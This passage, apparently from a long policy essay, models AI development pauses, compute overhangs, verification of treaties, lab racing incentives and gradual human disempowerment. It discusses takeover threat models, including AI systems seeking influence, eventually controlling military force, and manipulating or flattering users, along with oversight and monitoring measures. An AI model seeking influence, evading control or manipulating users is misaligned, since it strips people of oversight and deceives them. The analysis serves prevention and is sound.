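where s is the share of compute that goes to safety research and σ is 0.086 a month. The first 0.5 represents what staff learn without dedicated compute, for example by watching models in use. Extra compute has diminishing returns. If the developer put all its compute into safety, 20 times the usual share, knowledge would grow only 2.7 times as fast.

The risk of an irreversible loss of human control at any moment is

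λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × exp(−S).

The first term in the brackets is the danger of using a model of that capability, and the second is the danger of building a stronger one. Safety knowledge reduces both. Slowing down without learning anything would increase the total risk, because each model would be in use for longer.

At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, and three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. The table below shows the results of applying Gan's equations to a 12-month pause, assuming development then resumes its original path.

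| What the developer does during the pause | Pause at the start | Pause at month 12 | Pause at month 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all compute to customers | 57% | 65% | 84% |
| Keeps 5% for safety and gives the rest to customers | 40% | 52% | 77% |
| Moves the compute for capability research to safety | 15% | 31% | 63% |

Two of the pauses at month 16 are worse than no pause, because a model that is already dangerous stays in use for another year. A developer that switched the model off during the pause could avoid much of this risk.

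These figures rest on judgements and assumptions, not measurements. The 18 months and the 75 percent are the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan chose σ so that an initial pause with the usual safety research would reduce the risk to 40 percent, another of the group's estimates, which makes that entry in the table an input rather than a result. The division of compute, the square roots and the equal split between the two kinds of danger are also assumptions. Other forecasters start from much lower risks, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. The case for pausing early depends less on the starting risk than on the assumptions that danger rises steeply towards the end and that lessons from weaker models still apply to stronger ones.

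Gan also asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep risk below a ceiling and to delay development by at most a year. With a ceiling of about 5 percent a month for the whole industry, safety knowledge would have to make the final model 57 times less dangerous. That would take 17.2 of the 30 months available, even if all compute went to safety. If safety research were less than about 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could keep both promises.

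One policy can keep both promises, provided productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed level. It starts with a year of nothing but safety research, after which development repeats its original path. Compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only 12.5 percent of it and safety research can use the rest. The risk falls to 8 percent, but customers get no service for two and a half years. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, so a regulator can't yet know whether it could keep both promises.

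### Before, during or after the automation of AI research

The best argument for delaying a slowdown is that more capable AI could do more safety research. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) says he would prefer a global pause lasting decades. If that is impossible, he wants safety-minded companies to keep their lead over rivals and use it to slow down just before superintelligence, when their AI systems could contribute most to alignment.

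By Gan's equations, with 5 percent of compute going to safety, a pause at month 12 is as good as one at the start if safety research has become about one and a half times as productive. That is plausible if AI assistants do useful work that people can check. At month 16, safety research would have to be about 27 times as productive, because much of the danger has already passed and the current model is far more dangerous. Waiting for some automation could therefore help, but waiting until AI research is almost fully automated probably would not.

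Those two dates are only four months apart. METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic took 11 weeks, so a developer planning a late pause could easily miss the right moment.

A pause before automation carries less risk, but alignment results from it may not apply to later systems. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* adds that progress may partly catch up afterwards, making powerful AI arrive later but shortening the critical period. An early pause therefore best suits work that will stay useful whatever the next models are like, such as improving security, preparing inspections and passing laws.

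### Christiano's proposal to secure the research first

In November 2026, Christiano proposed that companies stop improving their algorithms until they can secure their model weights and research secrets. Patel notes that Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

His argument concerns a company that needs to stop in the middle of an intelligence explosion because its staff see that their models are becoming uncontrollable. If China has stolen the weights, or the methods for building such models, stopping would no longer halt the takeoff. The company would also expect a rival to overtake it, which would make slowing down harder when it was most needed. Christiano thinks there is a good chance of a leak or theft if a company builds very powerful AI and then delays using it. He also doubts that companies' risk assessments are good enough to show when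 things are going wrong.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, describes a broader condition, that both security and alignment must be ready before algorithmic progress resumes. Adding alignment could make the pause much longer, because there is no agreed test for whether people could control superintelligence. The narrower proposal, which requires only security, has a clearer end because outsiders can test security by trying to break in. However, AI will also help attackers, so the security standard has to rise as models improve.

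Gan's second paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), gives some idea of the value of better security. Its model adds a rival country that is six months behind the leader and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the rival has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up. Halving the rate at which ideas spread would let the leader pause for 15 months and reduce the global risk of catastrophe from 29 to 18 percent. Security could achieve only part of this, because rivals also learn from published research and released models.

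### The AI Futures Project's Plan A

Christiano's pause would give companies time to secure their work but would not settle what happens between countries. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out "Plan A", a detailed scenario that the group recommends but does not predict. In this scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

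In Gan's summary, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race, pause development in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume it in 2040. Each country declares its compute, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Developers train models only at audited sites and make their research transparent. The plan also aims to spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

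Before the full pause, the plan holds back better algorithms while hardware keeps growing. When the plan was announced, one critic objected that researchers might still discover an algorithm efficient enough to run dangerous AI on modest hardware, and that transparency would spread it everywhere, so the critic would restrict publication. Defenders answered that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, and that each government could use such an algorithm in a hidden project. The disagreement depends largely on whether major algorithmic improvements require experiments on large computers, which inspectors can find.

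The group now wants to start slowing development sooner. Lifland recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. If China seems determined to race whatever happens, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland expects making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead.

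Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls instead for legislation to limit how fast AI can improve AI. He suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day wait. If that policy stayed in place throughout the takeoff, it would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. The trial is useful practice, but a delay of that length leaves little time for new safety research.

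### Rivals who continue

A country that slows down alone may lose its lead. In Gan's model, the global risk is 80 percent if both countries race, 29 percent if only the leader pauses for a year to do safety research, and 27 percent if both do. The small difference between the last two figures is misleading, because Gan assumes that the first country to finish the takeoff safely ends the danger from the other. A two-year joint pause leaves a 7 percent risk under that assumption, but a 79 percent risk if the second country's takeoff remains dangerous.

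Some domestic rules could backfire. In Gan's model, a ceiling on monthly risk reduces the danger from the leader's AI models but raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent. The leader slows down most near the end, which lets an unrestrained rival catch up when the AI models are most dangerous.

In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) thinks the United States can slow research without losing its lead because its main advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. It could keep deploying AI while it limited research. This is a good argument for a moderate slowdown, but a country with less compute might still overtake one that stopped improving its models altogether.

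China also has to want an agreement. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept permanent second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI to get a mutual deal.

Another option, which Irving (2026) proposes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, is for one leading developer to stop capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume it if others don't follow. Alexander's objection to giving up a lead for nothing applies mainly to unconditional pauses. But Irving acknowledges that evidence about whether rivals have followed will be ambiguous. A fixed review date would at least keep the company from waiting indefinitely for a clear answer.

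### Stored-up hardware

A pause creates a compute overhang unless people also limit chips. In Gan's model, a developer that pauses for a year and then returns to full speed completes the takeoff 11.2 months after resuming, compared with 18 months without a pause. The year's pause therefore delays the end by only about five months. After a two-year pause, the takeoff lasts 6.5 months.

Plan A would let far more compute accumulate. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates that compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, 10,000 times as much compute would make research 100 times as fast at any given level of capability. If the agreement then collapsed, the resulting takeoff could be more dangerous than the one it had prevented.

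Supporters reply that much of the compute could go to safety research, and that a regulator could limit the share available for capability research after the restart. Plan A would also place data centres where governments could disable them if the deal failed, according to *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. But these protections require somebody to enforce a limit or shut down equipment just as cooperation is breaking down.

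Restricting the supply of chips from the beginning would be safer. A commenter from Lightcone, an organisation that contributed to the scenario, estimates that heavy restrictions could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, even if algorithms continued to improve slowly. But the restrictions would leave less compute for safety research and for everything else people want from AI.

### Why verification gets harder

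Growing compute also lets a country that breaks a pause advance faster. Suppose both countries pause and the one behind secretly resumes. It starts from the same point whenever it cheats, but has more computers if it cheats later, so the other country has less time to discover the breach and respond.

If inspectors detect cheating at an average rate of m times a month, and the other country has w months to respond, the chance of detecting it in time is 1 − exp(−mw). To keep that chance the same as w shrinks, m has to rise.

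| Months into the pause | Time for the rival to catch up | Detection rate needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 a month |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 a month |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 a month |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 a month |

In Gan's example, neither country would pay for a rate above 0.056, so voluntary cooperation lasts only until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, and inspectors can verify this, it lasts until month 25.5. But Gan made up the values the countries place on survival, control and monitoring, so these dates are not forecasts for a treaty. Catch-up time falls because compute grows, whatever those values are.

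In the example, inspecting often enough to deter cheating would give inspectors only a 32 percent chance of detecting a breach in time. Few governments would trust their survival to those odds. Plan A's five-year pause would need much cheaper or better inspections, or a limit on chip growth, which would also reduce the danger of a rapid restart.

Fast detection also matters between companies. Import AI (2026) describes a model in which firms with little trust in one another always race to disaster, but fast enough detection makes stopping self-enforcing.

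### Antitrust law and proposed legislation

Companies that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't have to wait for one.

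Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Antitrust law is less of an obstacle if a company decides on its own to pause, as Irving proposes, or if a law sets the limit.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and certain precursors and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that Casar's priority for the next Congress is a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

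### Keeping a pause going and ending it

Public concern can rise faster than governments can act. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) describes how a researcher's resignation from Anthropic in September brought 170 million views to a post warning about superintelligence. Plan A would have to keep its political support from 2029 to 2040, through at least two American presidential elections. If a pause prevented visible disasters, voters might conclude that it was unnecessary. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by acting while concern is high and requiring evidence of safety before development resumes, so that the pause doesn't depend on a new vote every year.

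The opposite worry is that development would never restart. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress depends on investors' momentum, so a pause would probably become a long AI winter. Katja Grace (2026) had earlier argued in *Live disagreements with people around me* that the risk of a very long stop is low, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. Grace's argument is convincing for a pause of a few months, especially if companies continue to sell their existing models. A decades-long ban could do more lasting damage to investment and expertise.

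### What to decide before a pause

Leaders need to agree on what would trigger a slowdown before they are under pressure to ignore it. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the monthly risk passes about 5 percent after 13 months, less than five months before the scenario ends. If a government needs three months to act, it has to start by month 10. A sensible trigger would be an outside estimate that AI could plausibly have tripled the pace of research, or a failed security test, whichever came first.

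A company or country acting alone could start with a six-month pause. In Gan's model, the rival needs a year to catch up, so some of the lead would remain for a later pause. An international pause could last longer, but the parties should agree on inspections and limits on new chips before it begins.

The plan should also assign people and compute to specific work. Security comes first, because a theft could make the rest useless. The other main task is to test whether reviewers can catch serious errors in AI-written safety research, by giving them papers in which another team has hidden such errors. If the reviewers' results haven't improved after three months, more time on the same methods will probably achieve little, and the researchers should change their approach.

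Development should resume only after outside attackers have failed to steal a test model and independent evaluators have confirmed that the safety work meets standards set in advance. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Where a regulator has the power, it should therefore make the final decision on whether to resume. It should also cap the compute available for capability research when work restarts, and decide in advance how far to relax these conditions if a rival is about to overtake the paused developer.

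## Judging whether a gradual loss of human control can be prevented

People could lose control of their societies through many small, sensible decisions to let AI do more, even if nobody misuses it and no AI system tries to seize power. A regulator who carefully checks every new model could still miss this danger, because no single model causes it. The loss of control can also continue after the takeoff ends, for as long as people keep handing decisions to AI.

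### When AI improves only what people measure

Christiano described one way this could happen in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works well on goals that people can measure quickly. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because nobody can quickly measure whether the help was good. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so AI may become good at persuading people before it becomes good at helping them think.

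The same could happen across society. AI that helps the police reduce reported crime might start by preventing crime, then switch to suppressing complaints because that is easier. Investors might own shares in increasingly profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into believing their money is having the effects they want. Reported crime and profits would keep improving after they stopped reflecting what people cared about.

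At first, people would notice such problems and respond with better measures or new rules. As the systems became more complex, finding a better measure would become too difficult for human reasoning alone. People would use AI for that too, and would again have to give it a measurable goal. Eventually, millions of systems, each pursuing a simple goal, would resist large attempts at correction. Christiano thinks there may be no moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong.

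The essay's second part describes AI systems that seek influence for themselves, and it ends in a more sudden breakdown. In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that the essay's wording hid the final outcome, AI control of the world's military force. Christiano agreed that he had miscommunicated. He expected that outcome perhaps a year after people lost the ability to steer events, so even this seemingly slow failure could happen within a short gradual takeoff. He also said that in his median outcome, people solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

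### How economies, cultures and states could stop needing people

Aligning each AI system with its owner's wishes might not prevent a gradual loss of human control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that society serves human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because economies and states cannot function without people. AI could end that dependence even if each system does what its owner asks.

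About 60 percent of US output goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. If AI replaced most workers, people would have less to spend and companies would have less reason to make what people want. In the milder version of this future, people live comfortably on investments or state payments but lose influence over what the economy produces. In the worse version, they can no longer compete with AI for land and energy, and some cannot afford necessities. Wages might give no early warning, since in a simplified model in the paper they rise as automation begins and collapse before it is complete.

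Culture has also depended on people. A belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI could create and spread ideas without that limit. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the loss of control starts in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. It cites social media algorithms as proof that automated selection of content has already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but researchers still disagree about how large those effects were.

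States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies and used AI to keep order would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a *rentier state*, which lives off resources such as oil. *Position* (2026) makes the same comparison and urges governments, before they lose their incentive to help citizens, to tax the text that AI models process. It says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizens are fairly prosperous but have little political power. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so a state's existing institutions matter as well as the source of its revenue.

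Using one part of society to correct another can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays an income to people who have lost their jobs. This prevents poverty, but those citizens now get their income from a state that no longer depends on their taxes. Letting the state regulate AI-made culture would give it power over what voters believe. Giving voters more direct power over the state would leave policy more exposed to whoever shapes the culture.

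Each step toward losing control may look reasonable to the person who takes it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the process as a build-up of local, often rational decisions to delegate. In a 2021 AXRP interview, Christiano gave two reasons people might not take back the work they have delegated. They may have no other way of doing it nearly as efficiently, and they may be unsure whether anything is going wrong.

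Estimates of the danger vary widely. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50 percent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. That is far more pessimistic than Christiano's median outcome, and nobody has the data to settle the disagreement.

### What a widening gap implies

In the notation of *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the gap between AI capability, C_AI, and the capacity to control it, C_control, widens when

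dC_AI/dt > dC_control/dt.

Suppose an organisation's AI makes 1,000 important decisions a month, and the number doubles every year. Staff can properly review 2,000 a month, and their capacity grows by 20 percent a year.

| Year | AI decisions a month | Decisions staff can review | Decisions without proper review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,400 | 0 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 2,880 | 1,120 |
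| 3 | 8,000 | 3,456 | 4,544 |

The gap widens from the first day, but staff can keep up for about 16 months. A positive rate therefore means that the safety margin is shrinking, but control may not have failed yet, and the organisation could still prevent failure by changing course before the margin runs out. Doubling the number of decisions that staff can initially review would postpone the shortage to about month 33, and slowing the growth of AI decisions from 100 to 50 percent a year would postpone it to about month 37.

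The gap between AI capability and human control can be dangerous even while it shrinks. If staff could review only 2,000 of an AI system's 10,000 decisions, adding capacity for another 500 would narrow the gap but still leave 7,500 unchecked. For society as a whole, nobody has a common scale for capability and control, and a single total could improve despite a fatal weakness in one area. A failure of control becomes permanent only if people lose every realistic way to restore it.

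### Testing whether extra effort would help

A slow-moving harm is more likely to be tractable if people can measure it, someone with the power to fix it has a motive to do so, feedback comes quickly, and people can reverse the step that caused it.

Wentworth argues that safety work should concentrate on problems that trial and error won't solve. He gives the example of leaded petrol in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. Lead made engines run more smoothly, but laboratory tests could not show that it would make whole populations less intelligent and more aggressive, because those effects took decades of large-scale exposure to appear. Drivers began using leaded petrol in the 1920s, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021.

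Feedback was slow, and the producers of leaded fuel also had a strong motive to play down the danger. Workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, and health experts soon warned about the fuel. Adopting it was partly reversible, since engines could run on other fuel and blood lead levels fell after the switch. But the switch did not undo the harm that lead had already done to children.

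Different parts of a gradual loss of control give different answers to the four questions. The answers below are judgements.

| Harm | Can people measure it? | Is there a motive to fix it? | How quick is feedback? | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI flatters users and misleads them | Partly, from conversations | Weak if users like the flattery | Days to months | Usually |
| Workers lose skills they no longer practise | Yes, by testing them without AI | Weak while the AI works well | Months to years | Yes, while experts remain to teach |
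| Workers receive a smaller share of income | Yes | Strong for workers, weak for many employers | Years | Yes, while workers have political power |
| A government stops needing its citizens | Only indirectly | Strong for citizens, weak for rulers | Years to decades | Perhaps not |

Flattery and lost skills are the easiest of these problems to work on. A government that no longer needs its citizens is the most likely to make the loss of human control permanent, and by this test it is also the hardest to prevent.

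### Indicators of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national output separately from labour and capital, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of new laws. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) suggests measuring how often people substantially intervene in AI-led work, and whether they examine a decision afresh before approving it.

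A low rate of intervention is hard to interpret by itself. Reviewers who overturn 2 percent of an AI's decisions are doing well if it is wrong 2 percent of the time, but badly if it is wrong 10 percent of the time. Managers can test the reviewers by planting known errors among the decisions and counting how many they catch.

The best existing measurements concern individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, from one week in December 2025, for those that could lead users to false beliefs or in which users handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions. A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048 percent. Some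 users later regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written for them.

The study also supports the first step of Christiano's argument. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. A model that Anthropic trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the riskier ones. A company that trained its AI on such ratings could therefore make this problem worse while its measure of user satisfaction improved.

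Moderate and severe risks also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but that comparison included only conversations that users had rated, so a change in who left ratings could explain the rise. More importantly, misleading one person differs from reducing humanity's influence over its institutions, for which no comparable measurements exist. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might cede authority before they detect the gradual loss. It says that even for military AI, researchers still need a formal definition of what they are trying to detect.

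### Limits on delegation

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model how relying on AI could erode the skills that people need to supervise it. Human skill, h, and AI skill, a, range from 0 to 1, and p is the share of tasks that a person delegates:

dh/dt = h(1 − h)[(1 − p)(1 − h) − fph]

dp/dt = kp(1 − p)[(1 − h)² − (1 − a)²].

Here f is the strength of forgetting and k is how quickly people change their habits. People's skill grows with practice and decays when they delegate. They delegate more whenever they expect the AI to make smaller errors than they would.

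The model has two stable outcomes. People either keep their full skill and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and lose the skill. If f is 2 and a person and an AI both have a skill of 0.5, a person who starts by delegating more than a third of tasks slides into full dependence. If both have a skill of 0.8, the threshold is only a ninth. Because AI help improves results at first, the person may see no reason to stop until the skill is gone.

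A cap on delegation could prevent this. By the same equations, long-run skill would be about 0.67 if delegation were held at 20 percent, and 0.33 if it were held at 50 percent. These numbers are illustrations, because Huang and Vishnoi did not design the model to match particular workers. A cap makes more sense for auditors, judges and military officers, who may have to overrule an AI, than for someone who uses one to format a spreadsheet.

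*The enrichment paradox* (2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion with a similar model. Once human capability in the model falls close to zero, it can't recover even if people remove the AI, because learning requires some existing skill. That assumption is too strong for a whole society, since complete beginners regularly learn from teachers and books. The more realistic danger is that the last experts retire before anyone notices the need for successors.

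Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to work mainly as stopgaps. The more money a limit costs, the more companies will try to get around it, and countries that adopt one may fall behind rivals that don't. A stopgap can still be valuable during a takeoff, because if people keep their skills for another year or two, that might be enough time to develop better oversight.

### AI that helps people reason and coordinate

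Some AI could strengthen human influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests in negotiations too fast or complex for humans, and better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining. Shulman went further in a reply to Christiano, where he said he thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo problems such as manipulative social media. He therefore expected things to end either well or very badly, without a long period of drift.

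Preventing a gradual loss of human control depends on people being able to recognise good advice. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord whose enemy is mixing gunpowder. One AI warns the lord that the powder will explode, and another says that the mixing is a ritual for seeing distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to tell which is right, and hearing the AIs argue may not help.

Users can also come to rely more on an AI adviser after it has passed its safety tests. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that an AI that can only talk gains power as its user stops questioning it, and that its own answers affect how soon this happens. Suppose 2 percent of its answers are harmful and the user catches every harmful answer they check. If they go from checking half of the answers to checking a tenth, the share of all answers that are harmful and go uncaught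 rises from 1 to 1.8 percent, even though the AI gives harmful answers no more often than before.

Nobody has shown that such tools increase people's influence over institutions. Developers could at least ask users a month later whether they still agree with a decision, and test whether people reason better afterwards without the AI, instead of judging the tools by immediate satisfaction.

### Legal requirements for human decisions

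A law could require a person to make certain decisions, such as whether to deny someone benefits or use force. This would keep someone responsible and preserve a job in which a person can refuse. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a reviewer also needs usable evidence, enough time, the authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. For example, an official who must approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each.

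A better law would limit the number of cases per reviewer, protect reviewers who refuse to approve a decision, and require regular tests with planted errors. If reviewers missed too many of these errors, the agency would have to slow or stop its use of the AI for that purpose. There is no measured evidence yet that such a law would preserve human influence, but the tests would provide some by showing whether reviewers were actually checking the decisions.

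### Whether institutions will adapt

The most common optimistic reply is that people will see the changes and respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for including feedback that makes matters worse but not the resistance that could slow the process. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier workers did. The European Union's worker protections may also help it absorb job losses, and such differences between countries make a uniform, worldwide loss of influence less likely.

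This is a good objection to any forecast that treats people as passive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy all developed better safeguards as people learned about their dangers. But resistance does not always succeed or stay peaceful. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and Jedlička expects that AI could cause serious social conflict. Early choices can also be hard to undo, such as the railway gauge Britain made standard in 1846.

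Adaptation is least reliable when the change is slow and its early effects are pleasant. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which governments rush from one visible emergency to the next while people's role in the economy steadily shrinks. Rising wages and better public services would make it even harder to win support for precautions. A short gradual takeoff might also be over before a legislature could act.

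The optimistic reply also assumes that people will keep the power they stand to lose. A strike works because employers need the strikers, and mass protest works partly because soldiers and officials may refuse to suppress it. Once AI can do those jobs, people might see the problem clearly and still be unable to fix it.

Extra effort could probably reduce this risk noticeably while institutions still depend on people, but much less afterwards. The most urgent task is to protect the sources of human power that would be hardest to recover. Governments could keep people in command of police and armies and give them a legal right to refuse unlawful orders. They could also give citizens an enforceable claim to a share of AI revenue that officials can't withdraw to punish dissent. Such laws are much easier to win while a government still needs its citizens' work and taxes.

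## Judging whether competition and concentrated power can be contained

Laws that protect citizens' power won't help much if rival developers lose control of their AI while racing one another, or if one group gets far enough ahead to ignore the law. A gradual takeoff affects both dangers because it tends to leave several developers competing. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued in 2014 that a slow takeoff gives competitors time to catch up, and that commercial developers would license copies of their AI for many uses.

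How many developers remain in contention depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gaps between them. *The Polarity Problem* makes a similar point about AI systems, starting from the assumption that one system will probably dominate if it gains power quickly compared with the lag before the next one appears. If the second-best developer is six months behind, that gap is a tenth of a five-year takeoff, but in a six-month takeoff the leader finishes as its rival begins. There is therefore much more reason to expect several powerful developers in a long gradual takeoff than in a short one.

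With several developers, the world depends less on any one of them getting everything right. If one company's AI turns on its operators, other companies' systems may help contain it, provided they don't share the same fault. But there are also more places to steal a dangerous model from, and a customer refused by one company can try another. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* accepts that powerful models would probably spread more widely.

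Competition also puts pressure on safeguards. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people raced under fixed rules and chose between safe and unsafe development, while the researchers varied the private cost of taking risks. Falling behind drove the unsafe choices. A game is weak evidence of how company boards behave, but it suggests watching the developers in second and third place as closely as the leader. Governments may react similarly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

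### Who bears the risk and who wins the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) adds competition to the takeoff model he used to study pauses. Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future earnings of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a basic business value, B, and one also wins a prize, Π, for commercial leadership.

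If lab n finishes the takeoff in month Tₙ, its chance of winning is

pₙ = exp(−κTₙ) / Σ exp(−κTₘ),

where the sum covers all the labs and κ expresses how much an early finish matters. Gan sets κ at 0.075 a month, so a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three are level.

Consider one lab deciding whether to take an extra month. The delay reduces only the danger from its own research, which is one Nth of the total when there are N labs. It also costs the lab r, the monthly discount on later earnings, and some of its chance of winning. The lab accepts the delay only if slowing every lab by a month would reduce the total hazard, H, by at least

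Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where π is the prize's share of the industry's value and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ. With three labs, r at 0.0025 and π at 0.5, the threshold is about 0.083. If the labs decided together, it would be only 0.0025, because one of them wins the prize whatever the speed. A month's delay that reduced H by 0.05 would be worth 20 times its cost to the industry, but no lab would choose it alone.

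| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs race, but each bears all the danger its research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Finishing early does not help a lab win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
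| One rule sets the same research share for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| The same rule may delay the finish by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Changing either incentive slows the race greatly because each makes the other worse. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates will take far greater risks for the same prize. If only one lab holds back, the effect is much smaller. When one lab adopts the 0.06 percent share, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent.

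These results illustrate how the incentives work but do not measure them. Gan again assumes a 75 percent risk at full speed, and chose κ so that three racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research. The model therefore can't show that the prize makes real companies race. The results also depend on the length of the takeoff. With the same κ, labs facing a nine-month takeoff spend 95 percent of their compute on capability research and finish in seven months, while those facing a 36-month takeoff spend 33 percent and finish in 39 months.

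The labs in Gan's model also each choose one research share and keep it, so none can slow down on condition that the others do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability exceeds what that knowledge can handle. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable but pacing is, even without a government. In between, either can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal models, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

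A voluntary agreement is therefore more plausible than Gan's model suggests, but only between companies that take the danger seriously and can observe each other's progress. Some might race even when achieving AGI has negative expected value. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that every firm does so once there are more than a certain number of them. As UChicago Harris (2026) explains, a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This also gives companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation that binds everyone.

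The more dangerous lab executives think the race is, the stronger their commercial reason to support the common rule. By Gan's payoff formula, the rule makes each lab's expected stake about 3.3 times as large if full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, but only about a fifth larger if the chance is 25 percent. Executives who think the risk is 5 percent would have little commercial reason to support a strict rule, so better evidence about the danger could change their incentives as well as their opinions.

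### How a modest lead could become decisive

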